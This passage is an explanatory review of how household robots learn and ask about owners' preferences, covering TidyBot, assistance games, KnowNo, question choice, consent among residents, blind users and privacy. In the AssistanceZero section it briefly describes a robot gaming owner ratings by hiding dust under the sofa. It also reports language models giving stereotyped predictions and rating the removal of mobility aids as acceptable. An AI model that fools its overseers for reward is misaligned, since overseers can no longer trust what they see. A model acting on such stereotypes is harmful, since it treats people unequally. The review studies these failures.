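1. The owner gives a few examples in writing, such as that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while black shirts and dark purple shirts go in the closet.
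2. A language model summarises the examples as a rule: light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet.
3. The model applies the rule to objects that the owner never mentioned.

Wu and colleagues show what happens when the model sees the new clothes but neither the examples nor the rule.

| New object | Where common sense put it | Where this owner's rule puts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
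| Black socks | Drawer | Closet |
| White shirt | Closet | Drawer |
| Navy socks | Drawer | Closet |
| Beige shirt | Closet | Drawer |

Socks in the drawer and shirts in the closet is a perfectly good system, but it is wrong for this owner every time.

They then tested the method on 96 written scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario had two to five places to put things and a few examples of one person's choices. The main model was a version of GPT-3.

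| What the model worked from | New objects put in the right place |
| --- | --- |
| Common sense alone | 45.6% |
| The person's examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
| The person's examples, summarised first | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a human | 97.5% |

Scenarios had 3.5 places on average, so random guessing would score roughly 30%. Common sense did better than guessing but was still wrong more than half the time. In the second row, the model had all the evidence it needed, but its prior often outweighed that evidence, so it gave sensible answers that didn't match the person's habits. Making it write the rule down first corrected much of this, as stating the preference before planning did in the Preference-based Planning experiment.

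Summaries can fail too. Sometimes the model only listed the objects it had seen, which didn't help with new ones. Sometimes it merged two places into one, so an owner who kept different things in the top and bottom drawers got a single rule about "drawers".

A real robot using the method put away 85% of 240 objects correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object that the robot had located, so the failures came from seeing and handling objects, which makes them capability failures by the test in the third section. The robot also had help that would be unavailable in most homes, including two overhead cameras and a list of every container's location.

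*RoboTidy* (2025), a more recent benchmark for tidying, says TidyBot has limited robustness across varied environments. TidyBot's rules also name only a container, which isn't enough for a job like laying a table. To compare TidyBot with its own system, *Set It Up* (2025) had to add the table's layout and each object's size to TidyBot's summaries.

### When the typical owner is rare

General knowledge's main weakness, as TidyBot's first row shows, is that it describes typical people rather than the person who gave the instruction. A better model would still have this weakness. Suppose a model correctly predicts the majority's answer to each of the eight yes-or-no questions about vacuuming, and 80% of owners agree with the majority each time. If the answers are independent, only about 17% of owners (0.8⁸) will agree with all eight of the model's choices, and the other 83% will disagree with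 at least one.

If 99% of owners agreed on each question, the figure would be 92%. General knowledge is therefore most useful where nearly everyone wants the same thing, as with steering around a toy brick or the safety questions in the ASIMOV benchmark. It is much less useful where households differ, as with the order of tasks in Preference-based Planning.

A designer can respond by putting the person's own habits first. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, train a small model from scratch for each person and room. The model learns by putting back objects that were removed from a few of the person's earlier arrangements. It scores each surface using what it has learned about that surface, the objects already there and a summary of the whole room. When one surface clearly scores highest, the robot uses it. The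 system consults a language model only when the scores are close, so general knowledge doesn't override the person's clear habits.

Collin and Ayub's system, APOLLO, can also decide not to put an object anywhere. Earlier tidying systems were usually designed as if everything they picked up belonged somewhere in the room, so they would find a place even for something the owner never wanted there. Collin and Ayub report initial evidence that APOLLO does better than earlier systems based on language models, while using the language model much less.

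However, a language model simulated the 30 imaginary users in their new dataset, using ten styles of organising, and the researchers adjusted how often those users left things unplaced. Users with the "Cluttercore" style leave out only 3% of the objects the robot has to decide about, while "Exclusionist" users leave out 72%. These differences make the test demanding, but the unusual people a language model invents may still be fairly typical. Collin and Ayub warn that the dataset isn't validated evidence of human preferences.

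### Guessing from who the owner is

A robot could also base its guesses on people like its owner instead of people in general. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* examines what might happen if it did. The researchers gave two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, short prompts that described a person by age, gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion or disability. In one prompt, a household robot had to decide whether its owner wanted the house very clean, moderately clean or just acceptable. In another, an office-cleaning robot had to predict whether the person's room would be clean, acceptable or dirty.

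For the owner's wishes, Mistral 7B treated the groups much alike, scoring between 90% and 98% on a scale where 100% means that every group was equally likely to get the lowest standard. GPT-3.5 treated the groups very unevenly on every task in the study. But the scale measures relative differences, so a model would also score low if it gave one group a 0.1% chance of the lowest standard and another group 1%.

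The predictions about dirty rooms were biased. GPT-3.5 gave most people almost no chance of having a dirty room, but gave at least an 80% chance to a child, a teenager, a young person, someone with ADHD and someone described as "Gypsy". Mistral 7B went above 50% only for a Black person. Neither model responded to "Romani" as it did to "Gypsy", although the two words refer to the same group in English. The models had evidently learned the associations of "Gypsy", which many Romani people consider a slur, rather than any fact about how people live.

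Combining characteristics changed the answers again. Mistral 7B gave a white autistic man about a 20% chance of having a dirty room and a Black autistic man about 50%. A robot that used such guesses to divide its time would give people different service because of stereotypes. The guesses would also be unnecessary, since the robot could look at the floor to see how dirty it is.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may well give different answers. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 half of the study, because OpenAI has withdrawn the access that the researchers used to get the model's probabilities. The risk still matters for a robot like the Ghent vacuum, which sends pictures of the people in the room to a model. The study used only written descriptions, but its researchers expect similar bias when a model learns someone's identity from an image.

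Removing every personal characteristic from the prompt wouldn't fully solve the problem, because some characteristics matter for some jobs. For example, a blind person may rely on things staying where they are. A robot with ordinary common sense might see their cup on a windowsill and return it to the kitchen, where they won't think to feel for it. If the robot knows that the owner is blind, it has a reason to be careful about moving things, but it still doesn't know where this owner keeps the cup or how clean they like the floor.

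The study also asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate tasks for a robot as acceptable or unacceptable. The only harmful task that all four rated acceptable was moving people's mobility aids out of their reach without permission. A robot that has learned what living rooms usually look like may treat a walking frame beside an armchair as out of place, but without the frame its owner may be unable to leave the chair.

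## When should the robot ask, and whom?

A tidying robot finds papers on the living-room floor and estimates a 70% chance that they are rubbish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 20 for throwing away papers somebody wanted, 1 for leaving rubbish on the floor, and 0.5 for interrupting the owner with a question. The robot should choose the action with the lowest expected penalty, which is the probability of a mistake times its penalty, plus the penalty for any question.

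| Action | Expected cost if 70% likely to be rubbish | Expected cost if 40% likely to be rubbish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Throw the papers away | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |
| Leave them | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot asks when the chance that the papers are rubbish is 70% and leaves them alone when it is 40%. It is less sure at 40%, but it has less to gain from asking, because leaving the papers risks only some rubbish on the floor. With these penalties, asking is best whenever the chance of rubbish is between 50% and 97.5%. If the penalty for asking were above about 0.95, the robot should never ask, because one of the other two options, leaving the papers or throwing them away, would always have a lower expected penalty.

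The robot can use an answer more than once. If similar papers turn up every week, leaving them at 40% carries an expected loss of 0.4 a week, so by the second week a question that settles the matter permanently has prevented at least as much loss as asking it caused.

The table also assumes that the owner answers correctly. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking at 70% has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20) = 1.17, and the robot should leave the papers where they are. Asking is worthwhile only if fewer than about 3% of answers are wrong.

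### Asking, watching and acting with one objective

The robot in this example knows what each mistake costs, but in a real home only the owner does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this into the problem itself in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now call their model an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same house and receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ), where *s* is the state of the house and *a*_H and *a*_R are their actions. Only the person knows θ, the parameters that determine what is worth how much. The robot starts with a prior over θ and sees everything the person does. Both players try to maximise

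E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(*s*ₜ, *a*_H,ₜ, *a*_R,ₜ; θ)],

the average total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ.

The formula contains no bonus for learning or for asking questions. The robot asks about the papers if it expects that knowing more about θ will improve its later actions by more than the penalty for asking. Watching may be better than asking immediately. Suppose the robot can vacuum the hall first, with a penalty of 0.2 for the delay, and half the time the owner will have filed or binned the papers by then. If they haven't, the robot asks, with a penalty of 0.5. The expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, slightly less than the 0.5 for asking straight away.

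The person also has a reason to teach. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot usually watches someone who acts as if the robot weren't there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 survey, points out that a robot that adopts the person's reward as its own might learn to drink coffee instead of making it. The survey adds that the robot would miss what the person could have shown it by making coffee less efficiently but more instructively. In an assistance game, an owner might slowly put one sheet of paper on the desk while the robot is looking, and the robot would interpret this as a lesson.

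*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistance games also remove an incentive to deceive. A robot trained on an owner's ratings can gain by pushing dust under the sofa if the video looks good. In an assistance game, the robot's reward depends on what the owner really wants, so fooling the owner gains it nothing. However, the robot still has to infer what the owner wants from their behaviour. If its model of the owner is wrong, it can be confidently wrong about θ, just like a robot that learns from ratings.

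### Why these games are hard to solve

An assistance game can be converted into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that can't see everything. In the original conversion, each step of the plan had to specify what the person would do for every possible θ. If the person has only two actions and θ ranges over the 256 versions of the vacuuming task from the first section, there are 2²⁵⁶ choices per step, or about 10⁷⁷.

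Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation needed by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows θ, which represents what they want. Their method also doesn't require the person to act perfectly rationally. In the larger problems it could solve, the person taught the robot, and the robot did better when it treated the person's actions as teaching. But according to Laidlaw and colleagues, studies before their own still used fewer than 20 possible goals.

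Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistant on a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It helps someone build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points.

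The program AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One neural network predicts what the person will do next and which actions will earn reward. The program then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. It was tested with a simulated builder on houses that were not used in training.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Actions by the simulated builder | Share of the house built by the assistant |
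| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | (none) |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player broke one extra block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

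The experiment shows that a program can act sensibly with a huge number of possible goals, but it didn't test asking questions, because the assistant could only move, place blocks and break blocks. The assistant also trained on a dataset of finished houses, with a reward that counted correct blocks exactly. Nobody has a comparable dataset of finished living rooms that records what each family wanted.

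### Asking when more than one plan is plausible

A robot can also decide when to ask without solving a game. KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know", was an influential early method for robots that plan with language models. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. KnowNo works like this:

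1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The program asks the language model which option is correct and records the probability it gives to each letter.
3. The program drops every option with a probability below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose from the remaining options or stop the robot.

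The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that can give a reliable error rate even when the underlying predictions are unreliable. Researchers collect *N* example scenes, mark the correct option in each, and record the probability the language model gave it. For the robot to succeed in a share 1 − ε of new scenes, they rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and use the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold.

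Suppose that in nine example scenes the model gave the correct option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.10. For a target of 80%, the threshold is the eighth-highest probability, 0.25. If a tenth scene resembles the others, its correct option is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has at least an 80% chance of reaching the threshold.

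With the threshold at 0.25, a robot that gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35 asks. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.15, it goes ahead with the plastic bowl. Raising the target to 90% lowers the threshold to 0.10, so the robot asks in both cases. Ren and colleagues used 400 example scenes and adjusted the threshold slightly to allow for the chance that the set was unrepresentative.

The method guarantees that

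P(the correct option passes) ≥ 1 − ε,

however poor the language model's probabilities are. A worse model simply tends to let more options through, and the robot asks more often. For tasks with several steps, the researchers rank each example by the lowest probability that any correct step received, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

To turn this into a guarantee about finished tasks, Ren and colleagues have to assume that new scenes come from the same distribution as the examples, that the person always answers correctly, and that the robot can carry out whichever step it chooses. The guarantee is also an average across scenes, so a robot that succeeds in 90% of them could still fail every time in one unusual household.

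Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo achieved their chosen success rates in simulation and on real robots, using 10% to 24% less help than the comparison methods.

Whether KnowNo asks doesn't depend on how bad a particular mistake would be. The table compares KnowNo with the cost rule for the papers, using the threshold of 0.25.

| Chance that the papers are rubbish | Cost rule | KnowNo |
| --- | --- | --- |
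| 40% | Leaves them | Asks |
| 70% | Asks | Asks |
| 96% | Asks | Throws them away |

KnowNo interrupts the owner over a small matter when it is 40% confident, but at 96% confidence it goes ahead despite a 4% risk of destroying something valuable. The expected loss from that risk is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for asking a question. A designer could set a much higher target for irreversible actions, but would then have to decide which actions are irreversible.

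### Choosing a question that people can answer

A robot that decides to ask must also choose which question to ask. Suppose the owner wants one of five cups: two red, two green and one white. "Is it the white one?" provides 0.72 bits of information on average, while "Is it a green one?" provides 0.97, because it divides the cups more evenly.

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated robot to ask questions in a task called Ask-to-Act. The robot must search a home for a particular object and can ask yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, location or size. It sees only what is in front of its camera, so it must also decide whether it has looked around enough to ask a useful question.

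The researchers used 83 simulated scenes, 63 for training and 20 for testing. A language model with access to the simulator's records worked out which questions would identify the object, and the robot earned reward for asking them. This method beat every other one they tried by 40.3% in unfamiliar scenes, and by 19.1% when the kind of ambiguity was unfamiliar too. Robots rewarded only for progress on the errand did little better than chance, so they didn't learn to ask good questions even though doing so would have helped them.

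Success rose with the number of questions allowed, but the answers came from a language model that simulated the owner and had been given the object the owner wanted. Real people may tire of answering, misunderstand a question, or forget the detail needed to answer it.

In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) tested questions on real people. They first had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close the picture, and rank the object's features by how memorable they were and how useful they were for identifying it. Printed text came first for books and drinks, and colour came first for cups. Size came last in all six categories, although it is one of the three things the Ask-to-Act robot can ask about.

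Their system asks about the most informative feature and uses the rankings to break ties. They compared its first question with two kinds of question written by Gemini 3.0 Pro, a vision-language model.

| How the system chose its question | Correct object identified | Average rank for ease of answering (1 is best) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model asked freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| The model had to ask about a single feature of its choice | 73.7% | 1.97 |
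| Most informative feature, with ties broken by the rankings | 88.5% | 1.36 |

When asked about books, the free model mentioned the shelf and one title before asking which book to bring. The new system asked whether the person wanted the red, orange or white one. People found the single-feature questions in the second row easier than the free model's, but those questions identified the right object less often, so keeping questions short isn't enough.

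Even with the best questions, 11.5% of exchanges ended with the wrong object. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that every answer is correct. The test was fairly easy, because Terashima and colleagues chose scenes in which one good question could resolve the ambiguity and left out objects that the model had failed to detect. The pictures came from one university campus, and most of the participants were probably in Japan.

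### Gaps that the robot doesn't notice

A robot can't ask about an ambiguity it hasn't noticed. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) warn that vision-language models are often overconfident when an instruction is ambiguous, and may choose the wrong behaviour. They also criticise KnowNo for assuming that the robot can carry out any plan. If an arm isn't precise enough to put a block in a hole, asking which hole the person meant won't help.

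In their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, the robot's policy proposes several sequences of movements. A learned model of the world predicts how each would end, and a vision-language model describes the predicted results in words. The program then compares these descriptions with the instruction, and includes "none of the above" among the options. Conformal prediction again sets the threshold:

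- If one result passes, the robot carries out those movements.
- If several pass, it asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to take over, and learns from the correction.

This closely matches the difference between specification failures and capability failures. The method did 30% better in ambiguous situations than steering without calibration. It also saves people effort, because answering a question is much easier than guiding an arm by hand.

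Calibration can't correct for an ambiguity that the people labeling the example scenes also missed. If they count "start vacuuming now" as correct in every scene, the robot will meet its target without ever asking whether someone is asleep.

Other systems leave out most of the open questions by design. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that can take a new instruction while working on an earlier one. Before changing its plan, the robot checks whether it knows which action the person wants and where. If either is unclear, it asks and offers a short list of interpretations. On 120 written test cases, its response to the new instruction matched the reference answer 74.2% of the time, which was 30 percentage points more than the best replanning method it was compared with, but only 15 points more than a language model used directly. "Vacuum the living room" names both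 an action and a place, so this check would not prompt the robot to ask about the hour, the noise or the fragile lamp.

Tests don't always reward asking, either. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that can ask which book someone means by "the book I was reading yesterday". It was compared with planners that couldn't ask, so in the main comparison every question received the same reply: "Do not ask follow-up questions. Make reasonable assumptions and continue planning."

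### Watching someone instead of asking

A robot that asked its owner all eight yes-or-no questions about vacuuming before each run would burden the owner by 8 × 0.5 = 4 points a day, which may be more trouble than vacuuming by hand. It could ask fewer questions by learning from what the owner has done before.

Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, built a system for vague requests such as "help me with the laundry". It observes which jobs a person does alone and which they give to the robot, and uses a vision-language model to rate what each job demands, such as bending down or lifting something heavy. A small statistical model then learns which demands the person prefers to leave to the robot. When a vague request arrives, the system writes a list of possible tasks and gives each one the score

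(relevance to the situation) × (estimated chance that this person would want help with it).

The robot asks about the best candidate actions, such as whether to pick up the sock from the floor, so the person still decides.

The researchers recorded three series of videos, each ending with the same laundry request. Before that, the person had asked for help only with things on high shelves in the first series, things on the floor in the second, and heavy things in the third. In 9 of the 10 trials with high shelves and all 20 of the others, at least one of the top two suggestions both suited the person's habits and helped to start the washing machine. Without the learned preferences, neither suggestion suited the person's habits in 7 of the 10 trials with high shelves and 6 of the 10 with heavy things.

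These suggestions took 56 to 76 seconds on average to appear, much longer than most people would need to pick up a sock. When the language model was set to reason less, the delay fell to between 20 and 24 seconds, but the successes fell to 8, 10 and 7. The researchers judged the suggestions themselves and haven't yet tested the system with users, so it isn't known whether people would want its help.

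### Whose answer counts?

All of these systems treat one person's answer as final, but many homes have several residents. Suppose a parent asks for the living room to be tidied, and the papers on the floor belong to a teenager. The parent may sincerely but wrongly say that they are rubbish. If there is a 70% chance that the papers are rubbish, an answer is worth having only if it is wrong less than 3% of the time, and the teenager is much more likely to be that accurate. The robot should therefore ask the person who knows about the papers and would suffer from losing them, even though someone else gave the instruction.

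Better information doesn't help when residents want different things. If an evening clean is worth 3 points to one person and the noise is worth −4 to another, a robot that maximises the total will wait until morning. But the robot has to get those numbers from the residents, and anyone who exaggerates will get their way more often. Giving everyone a veto would favour whoever wants the least cleaning. If the robot obeys only one phone, whoever holds that phone wins every dispute. The standard assistance game doesn't resolve these conflicts, because it has only one person and one θ.

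Guests have even less influence, since they never chose to have a robot around. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) proposes that roboticists borrow from the law on intentional harms, which distinguishes several kinds of consent. The household examples here are hypothetical.

| Kind of consent | Meaning | Example with a household robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual | The person is willing, whether or not they say so | A guest lifts their feet to let the vacuum pass |
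| Apparent | The person isn't willing, but it is reasonable to think they are | A guest nods to someone standing behind the robot |
| Presumed | The person hasn't agreed, but would if asked | The robot lifts a guest's coat out of spilled water |
| Constructive | A minor, justified act is allowed even if the person objects | The robot briefly keeps a guest away from broken glass |
| Reluctant | The person puts up with it without objecting | A guest says nothing while the vacuum drowns out the conversation |

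Reluctant consent is the easiest kind for a robot to misread. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who stays silent while the driver takes a route that brings back a painful memory. The silence might protect the driver in court, but they think a considerate driver would notice the passenger's discomfort and look for another route. A robot vacuum that learns only from complaints would take a guest's silence to mean that the guest was happy with the vacuuming.

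The legal categories show what a robot would need to recognise, but not how to recognise it. The paper proposes research and doesn't test a robot. It also draws on rules that courts developed for people, who can usually tell whether a nod is meant for them.

### Questions that a blind owner can't answer

Bhat and Zhao (2022), in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people who had used a robot vacuum. Many valued it because floors are large and hard to clean without seeing them. But seven had trouble with the app's room map, a picture on which the owner has to label each room. One participant, Tim, had never managed to do this. Another, Jen, suggested carrying the robot into each room and telling it the room's name, which would give it the same information.

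The same problem affects questions about objects. Terashima and colleagues' rankings favour colour and printed text, which a blind person can't see, and put size and material, which a blind person can feel, near the bottom. Tim had this problem with human helpers when he called customer service about replacing the brushes. The agents kept telling him to look for the blue lever, but he needed to know which wheel it was near.

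A sighted designer could also easily miss some of the participants' wishes. Fifteen of the 17 saw the vacuum as a tripping hazard, and one had already tripped over it. If it got stuck and its battery ran out, it couldn't beep, so one man searched the floor with his cane. Another participant, John, found the noise painful and ran the vacuum only when he was out, so he seldom used it during the pandemic. For these owners, the question of when the vacuum should stop includes where it should stop and whether it should save enough power to signal its location.

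The researchers recruited participants through an organisation for blind people in the United States and favoured those who had experience with several kinds of robot. The interviews therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often it does.

### The cost of being watched

Watching an owner may let a robot ask fewer questions, but it also reduces the owner's privacy. The home version of PARAssist examines a camera image every 2.5 seconds, or 34,560 a day if it runs continuously, and uses a week of the person's activities. It sends some of the images to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a model outside the home. The 15 demands it rates include grip strength, memory and attention, and come from scales that assess people's ability to work and live independently. A robot that learns which of these demands someone avoids has in effect begun to collect medical information about them.

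In the example of the papers, the only penalty for watching was 0.2, for the delay. If the owner also minded being filmed and this added a penalty of 0.1, watching would come to 0.55, and the robot should ask immediately. An assistance game can weigh privacy against asking only if its reward includes privacy. Otherwise, the robot will film as if nobody minded. The owner's discomfort also understates the harm, because the camera records guests and children, who gain nothing from having fewer questions to answer.

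People who can't see the camera are at a particular disadvantage. John, talking about drones, told Bhat and Zhao that it was distressing "that somebody else is watching you when you can't be watching them". A vacuum with a camera could put a blind guest in the same position. Other participants wanted to know what such machines were recording and why. The vacuum could announce this aloud, though that would be one more interruption.

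Asking a remote operator avoids interrupting the owner, but lets a stranger see into the home. The pilots who steered Tau's cleaning robots needed that view to do the work, but they didn't learn a customer's particular wishes from it. The robot still has to ask someone who lives there whether the family wants to keep its papers.

Seven of the people Bhat and Zhao interviewed already used remote helpers, through apps such as Be My Eyes that connect a blind person's phone camera to someone who can see. Some used these apps to find a stuck vacuum or check whether the floor was clean. They evidently accepted some strangers looking into their homes, but they chose when to turn on the camera and where to point it.
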